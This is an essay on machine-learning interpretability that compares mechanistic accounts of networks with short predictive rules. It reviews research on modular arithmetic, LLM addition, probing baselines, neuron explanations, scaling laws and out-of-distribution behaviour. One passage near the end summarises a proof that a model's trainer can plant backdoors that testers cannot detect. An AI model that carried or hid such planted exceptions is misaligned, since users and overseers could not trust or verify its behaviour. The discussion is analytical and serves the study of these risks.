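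*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained on the same task and describes a mechanism that looks quite different. In this account, neurons respond to cosets, sets of related shuffles such as all those that move the top card to third place. Suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to fifth place. The combined shuffle must then move the top card to fifth place, which only 24 of the 120 shuffles do. A few more facts of this kind are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

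The same network could support both accounts, because a pattern that depends only on where one card goes can also be written using a few of the matrices. A researcher who looks for the matrices will find them even if the network is tracking cards. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset account as a refutation of the earlier one. They have a stake in the result because they hope to extend their own theory to all groups.

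In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for structure that both earlier accounts had missed and used compact proofs to evaluate their new account. It gave a useful guarantee of accuracy for nearly half of the networks they trained, while neither earlier account alone gave one.

A compact proof is a stricter test of an account than checking whether it fits the activations, because anything the account leaves out weakens the guarantee. But an account that fails the test may be incomplete rather than false, and Wu and colleagues' account failed to give a strong guarantee for the other networks. The test also cannot rule out a rival account that would do equally well.

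### How language models do sums

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, followed how its features influenced one another, and checked important steps by changing activations in the original model. They found two pathways working at once. One estimates that the sum is about 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

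When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. A model's description of its own method is another output, and this one was wrong about the mechanism even though the answer was right. The model probably learned to explain sums from text that people had written, and learned separately how to do them.

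Other researchers have reached different conclusions about other models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that the models they studied rely on many simple heuristics. One neuron might respond when the result falls within a certain range, and another when a number fits some other pattern. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that match, and the correct answer usually gets the highest score. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers on a helix, a line that winds around as it rises, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so differences between models cannot fully explain their different findings.

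The heuristic and helix accounts of how a model adds may be closer than they sound. A wave that repeats every ten numbers carries information about the last digit, and a neuron that responds to the top of a long wave responds to a range of values. McCracken and colleagues describe neurons in small networks in both ways. But the accounts still differ in what they imply for repairs. If a model adds by heuristics, someone could correct one kind of mistake by changing a few neurons, while a fault in the helix might affect many sums.

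A model may also use several methods together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that compact, general mechanisms coexist with rougher shortcuts in language models generally. If so, the rule "it adds the two numbers" could be accurate for a model's easy sums without showing that different sums depend on different parts of the model.

### Too many explanations of one network

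All this counts against inferring a mechanism from outputs, but mechanists have a similar problem, because even with every weight and activation available, researchers can find several explanations that pass the usual tests.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of networks small enough to allow it. One task was exclusive or, where the output is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for parts of the network that could do the task alone and for ways to read those parts as logic gates. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both searches produced many incompatible explanations that fitted the network perfectly.

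*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. The output Y is 1 if either part is 1. Researchers often test an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out and checking whether the output stays the same. "Y depends on A" and "Y depends on B" both pass, because either part alone is enough to produce the right output. "Y depends on A or B" also passes.

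Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't help. The first two explanations are both incomplete and equally short, and because A and B play identical roles, no general preference for simplicity could favour one over the other. To tell the three explanations apart, a researcher has to set A or B to 1 while the input is 0.

| | Output when A is set to 1 and X = 0 | Output when B is set to 1 and X = 0 |
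|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 1 | 1 |
| "Y depends on A" | 1 | 0 |
| "Y depends on B" | 0 | 1 |
| "Y depends on A or B" | 1 | 1 |

Only the longest explanation is correct, so someone who wants a short account of the mechanism and tests it only by deleting parts could accept a wrong one. An engineer who trusted the first explanation might delete A to stop the behaviour, but B would keep it going. Researchers have found backups like this in real language models, where other components compensated for the ones they deleted.

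Causal abstraction is another way to test an account. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to something in the network's activations, and then copies those activations from one run into another. If the algorithm is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can be made to fit any network under fairly mild assumptions, so passing the test is little evidence that the algorithm is right. They then got perfect scores on this test for a language task, using models with random weights that could not do the task at all.

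This is the same problem as finding a chess game in a cloud. Researchers can make the network match the algorithm by putting the algorithm into the translation, so Millhouse's requirement that the translation be short applies here too. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that a perfect score means little unless researchers also say how complicated a translation they allowed. It doesn't show that the matches researchers find with simple translations are illusions.

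### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, spots in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many spots that some seemed to respond by chance, and they had not corrected for this.

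Networks with random weights are interpretability's version of the dead salmon, since they have learned nothing that an explanation could describe. The paper's researchers trained probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then repeated this on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Many researchers would take the first result alone as evidence that the model represents sentiment.

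The probable explanation is that a review's words are already in the input, and enough information about them survives even when random weights scramble it. In this experiment, the researchers estimated how surprising a result would be for an untrained network with the formula

p = (1 + m)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of random networks and m is how many of them did at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as about 0.01. Twenty are already enough to bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the comparison need not cost much.

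Some findings passed this test. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies, although this margin was much smaller than the margin over a simple baseline. In another model, probes recovered the locations of places around the world more accurately from the trained final layers than from random ones. Training therefore produces some of the structure that probes find, but comparing a probe only with guesswork exaggerates how much.

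Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement. It shows that training produced some mechanism in the network but not which one, so it would not have distinguished between the three explanations of the network with two pathways.

### What would narrow the candidates

Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In the example with A and B, two extra interventions were enough. Mechanists have an advantage here because they can change a network's activations, which may distinguish two networks that give the same outputs for every input. Someone who has only the predictive rule can try more inputs, but that can't distinguish such networks.

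Researchers can also limit the explanations they consider, for instance to those with a simple translation between the algorithm and the network. This is legitimate as long as they present the limit as an assumption and not as a finding. If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Barez and colleagues describe a wider call in the field for claims that other researchers can refute and reproduce.

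New predictions would help most where rival explanations imply different results from changing the network. Sager and colleagues' concentrated and spread-out networks gave similar answers, but they behaved differently when the researchers deleted neurons or retrained the networks to subtract. If one team thinks GPT-J adds with a helix and another thinks it uses separate heuristics, both could likewise predict which other sums it will answer differently when someone alters a particular neuron.

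Mechanists who believe that every network has one true algorithm can accept all of this, since they also need evidence that singles out that algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead holds that no explanation is correct for all purposes, but that there is an objective answer to which is best once researchers have fixed the question, the allowed kinds of explanation and the measure of error. This is close to the stricter version of the purpose view, and also allows several explanations to tie.

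The researchers designed the two-pathway network, so they knew in advance which interventions would distinguish between the explanations. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose it is an unsolved problem.

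## How much of a large network short rules capture

Addition modulo 113 takes one line to state, so it is not surprising that a one-line rule predicts a network that has learned it. A large language model has learned facts about many subjects from an enormous amount of text, and there may be no short rule for what it does. If so, the compression view would have little to offer for the networks that people most want to understand, and the view that asks for a short account of the mechanism would have the same problem.

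### Three rules for noughts and crosses

Lillicrap and Kording give the fullest argument that large networks have no short description. They begin with noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, although a player who follows three rules can never lose. They estimate that Go has around 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games even if only the reasonably likely ones are counted, based on 800 moves with 100 possibilities each. A yes-or-no fact can halve the number of remaining games, so eighteen such facts could single out one game of noughts and crosses, but Go would need about 5,300. Lillicrap and Kording call knowledge that only halves the possibilities in Go "essentially useless".

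Lillicrap and Kording also think that the rules of good play in Go have a heavy tail, meaning that after a player has learned any reasonable number of them, the rest together would still improve the player's game a great deal. They judge that people's long efforts to distil Go into instruction books have largely failed.

The same argument applies to knowledge of the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could work out one of these facts from the others. People can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and they seem to know over a megabyte (eight million bits) of information about their own language. A network that performed as well as a person would have to store a comparable amount.

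The code that trains a network is short by comparison. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Students can understand this code and engineers can adapt it to new problems, whereas trained weights are useful mainly for the task they already perform. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks and brains learn. But as with the addition network's training script, someone with the code still has to find out what the trained network does. The code is also short only because it leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording agree nobody can communicate compactly.

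### From a complicated world to a long description

The counting argument about Dennett's frames supports part of this. If a network answers a million yes-or-no questions and the answers follow no pattern, describing them takes about a million bits. Any rule that predicts all the answers must therefore contain that information in some form.

The number of possible games is weaker evidence. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 10,000, and whoever takes the last match wins. It has about 10²⁶⁰⁰ possible games, far more than the estimate for Go, but the second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four matches after each turn.

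Failed attempts at compression are better evidence that large networks have no short description. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of the compressed networks either. These failures don't prove that no short description exists, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find one or prove that it is impossible.

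Lillicrap and Kording also set a very high standard, because they want a description that could do the network's job. They reject simplified models of complex tasks because such models tend to perform badly. Someone who only wants to predict the network may need much less. The rule "it wants to win" helps predict the result of a Go game, even though it doesn't help anyone choose a move. Lillicrap and Kording concede that a simplified model of how people move their eyes might be useful for prediction, as temperature and pressure are for a gas. They doubt that this comparison holds for harder tasks, since the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history.

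*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, makes a similar argument about computation instead of length. A system is computationally irreducible if predicting its later states requires going through every step in between. The essay argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible, as ecosystems often seem to be, so that the most efficient way to predict one is to run it. This is a conjecture from analogy, and it is false of some networks. For example, the addition rule gives the network's answers without any of its multiplications.

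The essay also makes an exception for coarse predictions. Ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest even when they can't say which tree will fill a particular gap. A commenter adds that people can predict a win for AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, without predicting its moves.

The world is too complex for a short rule to capture everything a knowledgeable network does, but a short rule could still capture much of it. Experiments are needed to find out how much. One example is the set of preferences that researchers fitted to language models' choices, though it covers only a narrow kind of question.

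### Predicting the next word by counting

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how well he could reproduce all of a small language model's predictions by counting words in its training data. He trained the model, which has 160 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

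Each of his rules uses up to seven of the most recent tokens. For each position, the rule requires the same token, allows any token or leaves the position out. It then gives the next token t the probability

R(t) = (times t followed the pattern) / (times the pattern occurred with any next token),

using counts from the training stories. In one story, the model had to continue a sentence about a girl called Roxy who "loved to" do something. The matching rule looked for a full stop, then any token, then "loved to". Both the rule and the model predicted "play", although the story's next word was "climb".

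Nguyen tested the rules on 100 stories that he had kept out of training. When he used the best rule for each token, the rule's top prediction matched the model's 78% of the time, or 79% when he chose the best rule by a different measure. For a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. On the children's stories, the match stayed at about 78% for models ranging from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights.

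These figures overstate how well anyone could predict the model, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each token after running the model. He compared the model's probabilities with those of every rule and kept the closest, which someone who doesn't yet know the model's output can't do. Nguyen says his rules are "descriptive" and do not explain when or why a particular rule will fit.

A single fixed rule is a fairer test. Nguyen used one, a back-off rule, as a baseline. It finds the longest run of up to seven recent tokens that occurs in the training data, and predicts the token that usually followed it. The rule matched the model's top choice 56.7% of the time on the stories and 43.9% of the time on Wikipedia.

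Choosing a rule takes more than half as many bits as naming a token directly. The vocabulary contains 32,678 tokens, so naming one takes about 15 bits. Nguyen gives the number of distinct rules as 378, but his figures for contexts of one to six tokens (2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233) follow a series whose next term is 610. Choosing one of 610 rules takes about 9.3 bits. The sender also has to signal when the rule fails and then name the correct token.

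| How the sender describes the model's top choice | Match | Bits to choose the rule | Bits for failures | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name each token | – | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Back-off rule | 56.7% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Best of 8 rules that use only the last few tokens | 65.6% | 3 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Best of all 610 rules | 78.0% | 9.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |

The least accurate of these rules therefore gives the shortest description. The full set of rules could still give a shorter one if a few of them fitted most of the time, because the sender could use short signals for those. But signalling the choice of rule would have to take less than about 3.4 bits on average. The full set also approximates all of the model's probabilities well, not only its top choice, and the table doesn't show this. On a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, the average distance from the model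 was 0.27 for the best rules and 0.47 for the back-off rule.

All the rules also depend on the counts, which someone could rebuild from the training stories. The stories contain 480 million tokens and take about 7.2 billion bits without compression, while the model's weights take about 5.1 billion bits at 32 bits each. Even the back-off rule is therefore no shorter than the model unless a person already has the stories, in which case it takes only a few lines of code. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's division between short principles and a mass of data that nobody can summarise.

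Nguyen also trained the same model five times on the stories in different orders. Where the five versions made similar predictions, a rule usually fitted well, even if the phrase was rare in the stories. Rules that used four tokens or fewer fitted the model worse late in training than they had earlier, while those that used six or seven kept improving. Nguyen doesn't expect word counts to describe the most capable models well. These rules can't express what a model does when it writes a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

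### A formula for learning from a prompt

Language models can also pick up a pattern from their prompt and apply it without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a short formula for how this ability changes during training in small transformers.

One of their three artificial tasks used imaginary urns, each containing several types of ball in random proportions. The network saw a series of balls drawn from one urn and predicted the next. The researchers varied the number of urns in the training data, D, and the number of training steps, N.

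A network can do this task by memorising the contents of all D urns, working out which ones the draws probably came from, and predicting accordingly. It can also generalise by ignoring the training urns and relying on the current draws. If there are eight types of ball and four of the first ten were red, the generalising strategy gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28%. The added 1 and 8 stop the estimate from depending too heavily on a short series.

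Wurgaft and colleagues predict the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies. If p is the weight on memorising, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data than generalising does. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of memorising and generalising, which the researchers estimated by running file-compression programs on the code and data that each strategy needs. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the simpler generalising strategy gets most of the weight. As N grows, the evidence for memorising builds up and the network gradually shifts towards it. More urns make memorising more complex, which delays the shift. The formula trades off complexity against accuracy in the same way as MDL.

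For each version of a task, the researchers fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to networks saved at different points in 11 training runs. An earlier method that fitted the weights separately for each case would often have needed over 900 numbers. The formula doesn't use the network's own weights, yet it explained 97% of the variation in the network's outputs when the task was fitting lines to noisy data. It agreed with the network 92% of the time on a classification task, and its rank correlation with the network's outputs on the urn task was 0.97.

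It also made a new prediction, that the training time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than proportionally with the number of urns. All but the last two measured times agreed with this prediction.

This is strong evidence that a short rule can predict more than one finished network, and it suggests why the network's behaviour changes. It doesn't show that such rules exist for complicated data, because the researchers generated all their data from simple recipes. Even here, calculating the memorising prediction requires the contents of every training urn. The researchers tested the formula on data like the training data and note that a task with more than two plausible strategies would need a larger formula.

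Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their formula's success at prediction is evidence that it is faithful to the network. The clock and pizza networks are a reason for caution. A network could produce this mixture of predictions without calculating the two strategies separately, and the researchers say they do not explain how the network combines them.

### One sentence for every neuron

Accounts of what happens inside language models have so far covered less. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 was given five passages that had strongly activated a neuron and described what they had in common. It then used that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other passages. The explanation's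 score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

Each explanation is a compact predictive rule for one internal part. At 100 characters each, the whole set would take about 250 million bits, around half a percent of the size of the model's 1.5 billion weights. This is impressive compression if the explanations are accurate, but reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person over a hundred eight-hour days.

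Most of GPT-4's explanations of neurons are inaccurate. When OpenAI announced its researchers' work, it said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated an average score of 0.160 for a sample of 400 neurons. An explanation with that score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in its neuron's responses.

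Chen also found a rule that did better without using the explanations. In the test files, the passages that activated a neuron most strongly come before the others, so a rule that predicts activity in the first five passages and none elsewhere scores 0.227. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated. But it shows that even a modest score may reflect how researchers built the test.

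A high score wouldn't establish that the neuron does what the explanation claims, either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations by intervening on the neurons, and found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. One likely reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists among the limitations of the original work.

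Researchers therefore moved on to the features that sparse autoencoders find, hoping each would have one meaning. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that it could automatically explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Chen's tests suggest that these explanations contain real but limited information. Chen tested 49 features of a small version of GPT-2 on ordinary text, cut at random points so that a rule could gain little from a word's position. A model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Even the higher correlation leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

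Other tests give much better results. Neuronpedia, a website that stores such explanations, shows a language model a passage with some words marked and asks whether the marked words fit the explanation. The models scored 84% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. But in most of the passages that activated a feature, the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. Chen's rule "say yes if the middle word is marked" scored 98%, although Chen had to reconstruct which words the website had marked. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise found that choices in the testing procedure cause most of the variation in such scores.

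### From explained parts to explained outputs

Even perfect explanations of individual features would not show how much of a model's output they account for, because that also depends on how the features combine. When Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even these successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is their own judgement about prompts they chose, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary use that the method can explain.

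Bushnaq and colleagues give a more objective figure. When their model ran on only its needed pieces, it did as well as the original had after 12% of its training. It could still choose the same next word as the original more than 12% of the time, because models learn the easiest predictions first. A model with an eighth of the training would probably agree with the finished one about most common phrases. For the same reason, comparing this 12% with Nguyen's 56.7% doesn't show that counting words captures nearly five times as much of a model as its needed pieces do.

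Rules that predict a network's outputs are easier to find than accounts of its internals, and they currently cover a wider range of text. Where accounts of internals exist, they are more useful for repairs. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and the difficulty of studying larger models among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

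### Laws of training instead

If short rules capture only part of what a trained network does, researchers could look for short rules about how it came to be that way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of this kind is emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. Training repeatedly applies an update such as

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

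where θ stands for all the weights, L is the error, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Researchers can therefore see the equation that governs the network and measure every quantity in it. The difficulty is working out what it leads to when there are millions of weights.

Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of progress. Mathematicians can fully solve some simplified networks, and others become easier to analyse when treated as infinitely wide or deep. Simple laws describe some overall measurements of real networks. Researchers increasingly understand how settings such as the step size affect training, and they keep finding the same phenomena in different networks.

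Scaling laws are the best-known of the simple laws. They often have the form

L(N) = L(∞) + A/N^α,

where N is the amount of training data and L(∞) is the error that would remain however much data the network saw. If α were 0.5, a hundred times more data would cut the rest of the error to a tenth. Wurgaft and colleagues assumed a law of this form when they derived their formula.

Another law predicts sharpness, which measures how steeply the error curves around the current weights. With a single weight x and an error of ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, each update multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size. If S is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away, so training should fail. In many networks trained on all their data at each step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and hovers there while the error continues to fall. So someone who knows the step size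 can predict one property of a network with millions of weights without training it.

This goes further than Lillicrap and Kording's proposal to study the training code, because a law can provide part of the answer before anyone runs the code. But Simon and colleagues deliberately leave out most of the detail to describe averages and other overall properties of a network. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, which may well include the network that adds modulo 113.

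Laws of training predict what a given design and dataset will produce on average. An engineer can use them to decide how large a network to build or how long to train it. They don't explain why a particular network gave a particular answer, which often depends on details such as the random starting weights that determined the addition network's frequencies. Someone with a perfect scaling law for a language model would know how well it would predict text overall, but not which words it would get wrong.

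## Whether rules hold on inputs no one has tested

People who rely on a network mostly give it inputs that nobody has tried. A compact rule that has predicted every answer so far may still fail on the next one. If mechanistic accounts predicted such failures better than rules fitted to past answers, that would be a strong practical argument for the mechanism view.

### One exception in a million

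Suppose a network follows a rule on every input except one in a million. The chance that 100,000 randomly chosen tests all miss the exception is

0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905.

The testers therefore have about a 90% chance of missing the exception. If people then ask the network ten million questions a day, they will encounter the exception about ten times a day.

| Random tests | Chance of missing the exception |
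|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

Someone who runs n random tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100,000 tests, that bound is about one in 33,000.

MDL favours the rule without the exception. Suppose the inputs fall into a million equally common kinds, and the network breaks the rule on one of them. Naming that kind takes about 20 bits, and stating that it is an exception and what the network does there might take another 10. These 30 bits don't shorten the description of the test results, because the tests contain no failures. If every extra bit halves a description's weight, as in Orseau and colleagues' method, the simple rule gets about a billion times the weight of the rule with this particular exception.

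That is weak evidence that the network has no exceptions, because about 905,000 kinds of input are still untested and an exception could be in any of them. Adding up the weights of all these possibilities gives odds of about 1,200 to 1 against an exception, up from about 1,100 to 1 before the tests. The tests therefore add little to the tester's confidence, nearly all of which comes from the 10 extra bits needed to state an exception in the language.

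Testers can do better than random sampling if they have some idea where a network might fail. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a network can plant exceptions that testers cannot feasibly find by querying it, if secure digital signatures exist and the testers have limited computing power and no access to the secret key. Under further cryptographic assumptions, they proved a similar result for testers who can read every weight of two special kinds of network, so looking inside a network isn't guaranteed to reveal every planted exception either. These results concern sabotage and don't show that accidental exceptions are equally hard to find.

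### Orbits without gravity

Tests that are all of one kind can also miss a common failure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

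The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. It is tempting to conclude that the network had learned this law. But Kepler could predict orbits very accurately from their elliptical shape, decades before Newton explained them, so accurate predictions of positions don't require the law.

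To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it some further training on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it still predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One of them was

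F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which leaves out both the distance and the other mass. The researchers also trained a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, and its predictions gave the correct law every time.

This comparison was not entirely fair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a record of positions contains little information about mass, which is part of the formula for force. But the positions reveal the distance, and three of the five formulas left it out. A search program also returns some formula even when the predictions follow none, so the results are better evidence that the network had no single law than that it had five different ones.

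Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the transformer failed to recover the law.

Networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello had a similar limitation. Their top-ranked moves were legal at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained one to report the position of every piece, it often got the board wrong, but the board it reported frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. It seems to have tracked enough of the board to choose a legal move. So a network may not use the whole board when it learns a new task, even though probes can read the board from such networks' activations.

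The orbit predictions therefore show only that the network predicts the positions of planets in systems like these, which is a much weaker claim than that it has learned the law of gravitation. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats a network's understanding of its subject as a matter of degree that depends partly on the range of conditions its predictions cover. He argues that deep networks often have a "fractured" understanding, made of pieces that are each reliable in a limited area. The orbit network fits this description well.

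### Simplified networks that go wrong

Examining the orbit network's internals might have revealed that it lacked a general law. But any account of a mechanism leaves things out, and an omission that makes no difference on familiar inputs may matter on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by turning simplified descriptions of networks into working networks.

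Researchers trained small transformers to complete strings of nested brackets. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is ")". The strings contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network's second layer compares activations to find the last unclosed opening bracket. The researchers compressed these activations to four dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. The simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, but it often disagreed on new patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. The compressed activations seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and to lose finer distinctions.

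Another simplification restricted the network's attention to the single best-matching bracket. On strings nested more deeply than any in the training data, the original network got about 75% of the closing brackets right, and the simplified version did slightly better. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

The same thing happened with networks that had learned to predict the next character in Java programs. The researchers simplified one part that seemed to help a network repeat words from earlier in the program. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in other programming languages. There was no such drop on Java programs with unusually deep nesting, so whether a simplification holds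 can depend on how the new inputs differ.

One likely reason is that researchers keep whatever varies most on familiar inputs, which may not be what the network needs on harder ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), for example, a network reduced to the two directions in which its activations varied most could still recognise an easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a hard one until at least four directions were kept.

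These results are a problem for the view that understanding a network means having a short account of its mechanism. The details that a short account leaves out may determine what the network does on new inputs, and description length measured on familiar inputs does not show whether they do.

### Which rule will a network follow?

For a more direct test, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, like "(()())", and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets.

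The counting and nesting rules disagree about strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so fitting a short rule to those answers would have produced the same rule for every network. Under MDL, that rule would have been counting, because checking the nesting requires counting and a further condition. But the networks differed widely on the new strings. Sixty-six accepted every one, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule implies. Another 18 judged strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one, although none had used this rule on familiar strings.

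The researchers then looked at how each network distributed its attention on familiar strings. Some had an attention head that distinguished places where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which a person checking the nesting would also look for. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. However, about a third of the networks that rejected most of them had no such head.

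They compared this method with predictions based only on how each network was built and trained. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Evidence | Other networks with the same settings available | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
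| The attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Someone who had already tested similar networks did better by ignoring the internals. Examining them helped when the settings were new, which is the more relevant case for anyone building a new kind of model.

This success did not depend on knowing what the heads did. Li and colleagues also studied 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary to the front. A head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences helped predict which models would move it in new ones, with a score of 0.76. But disabling these heads barely changed what the models did, so the heads were useful only for prediction.

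In the bracket networks, the researchers first sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. One kind supported the nesting rule and another worked against it, though both were more common in networks that followed the rule. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling either kind tended to weaken the rule. The evidence that a head can suppress the rule its presence predicts therefore depends on how the researchers sort the heads.

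Flattening the attention in every head, so that it no longer singled out particular brackets, reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new strings. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly related. Mechanists who disable a part to test it may therefore conclude that it does nothing, even though the network relies on it for inputs they haven't tried.

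Li and colleagues present their results as a reason to judge interpretations by how well they predict behaviour, whether or not they describe causes. But the results only partly support the compression view. Their predictor is a short rule about activations, and nobody could have found it from the networks' outputs on familiar inputs alone. They also had hundreds of small networks and knew in advance which two rules to distinguish. Someone predicting the behaviour of one large language model usually has neither advantage.

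### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Knowing causes did help with prediction in an experiment on a larger model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, would answer questions correctly after they changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter.

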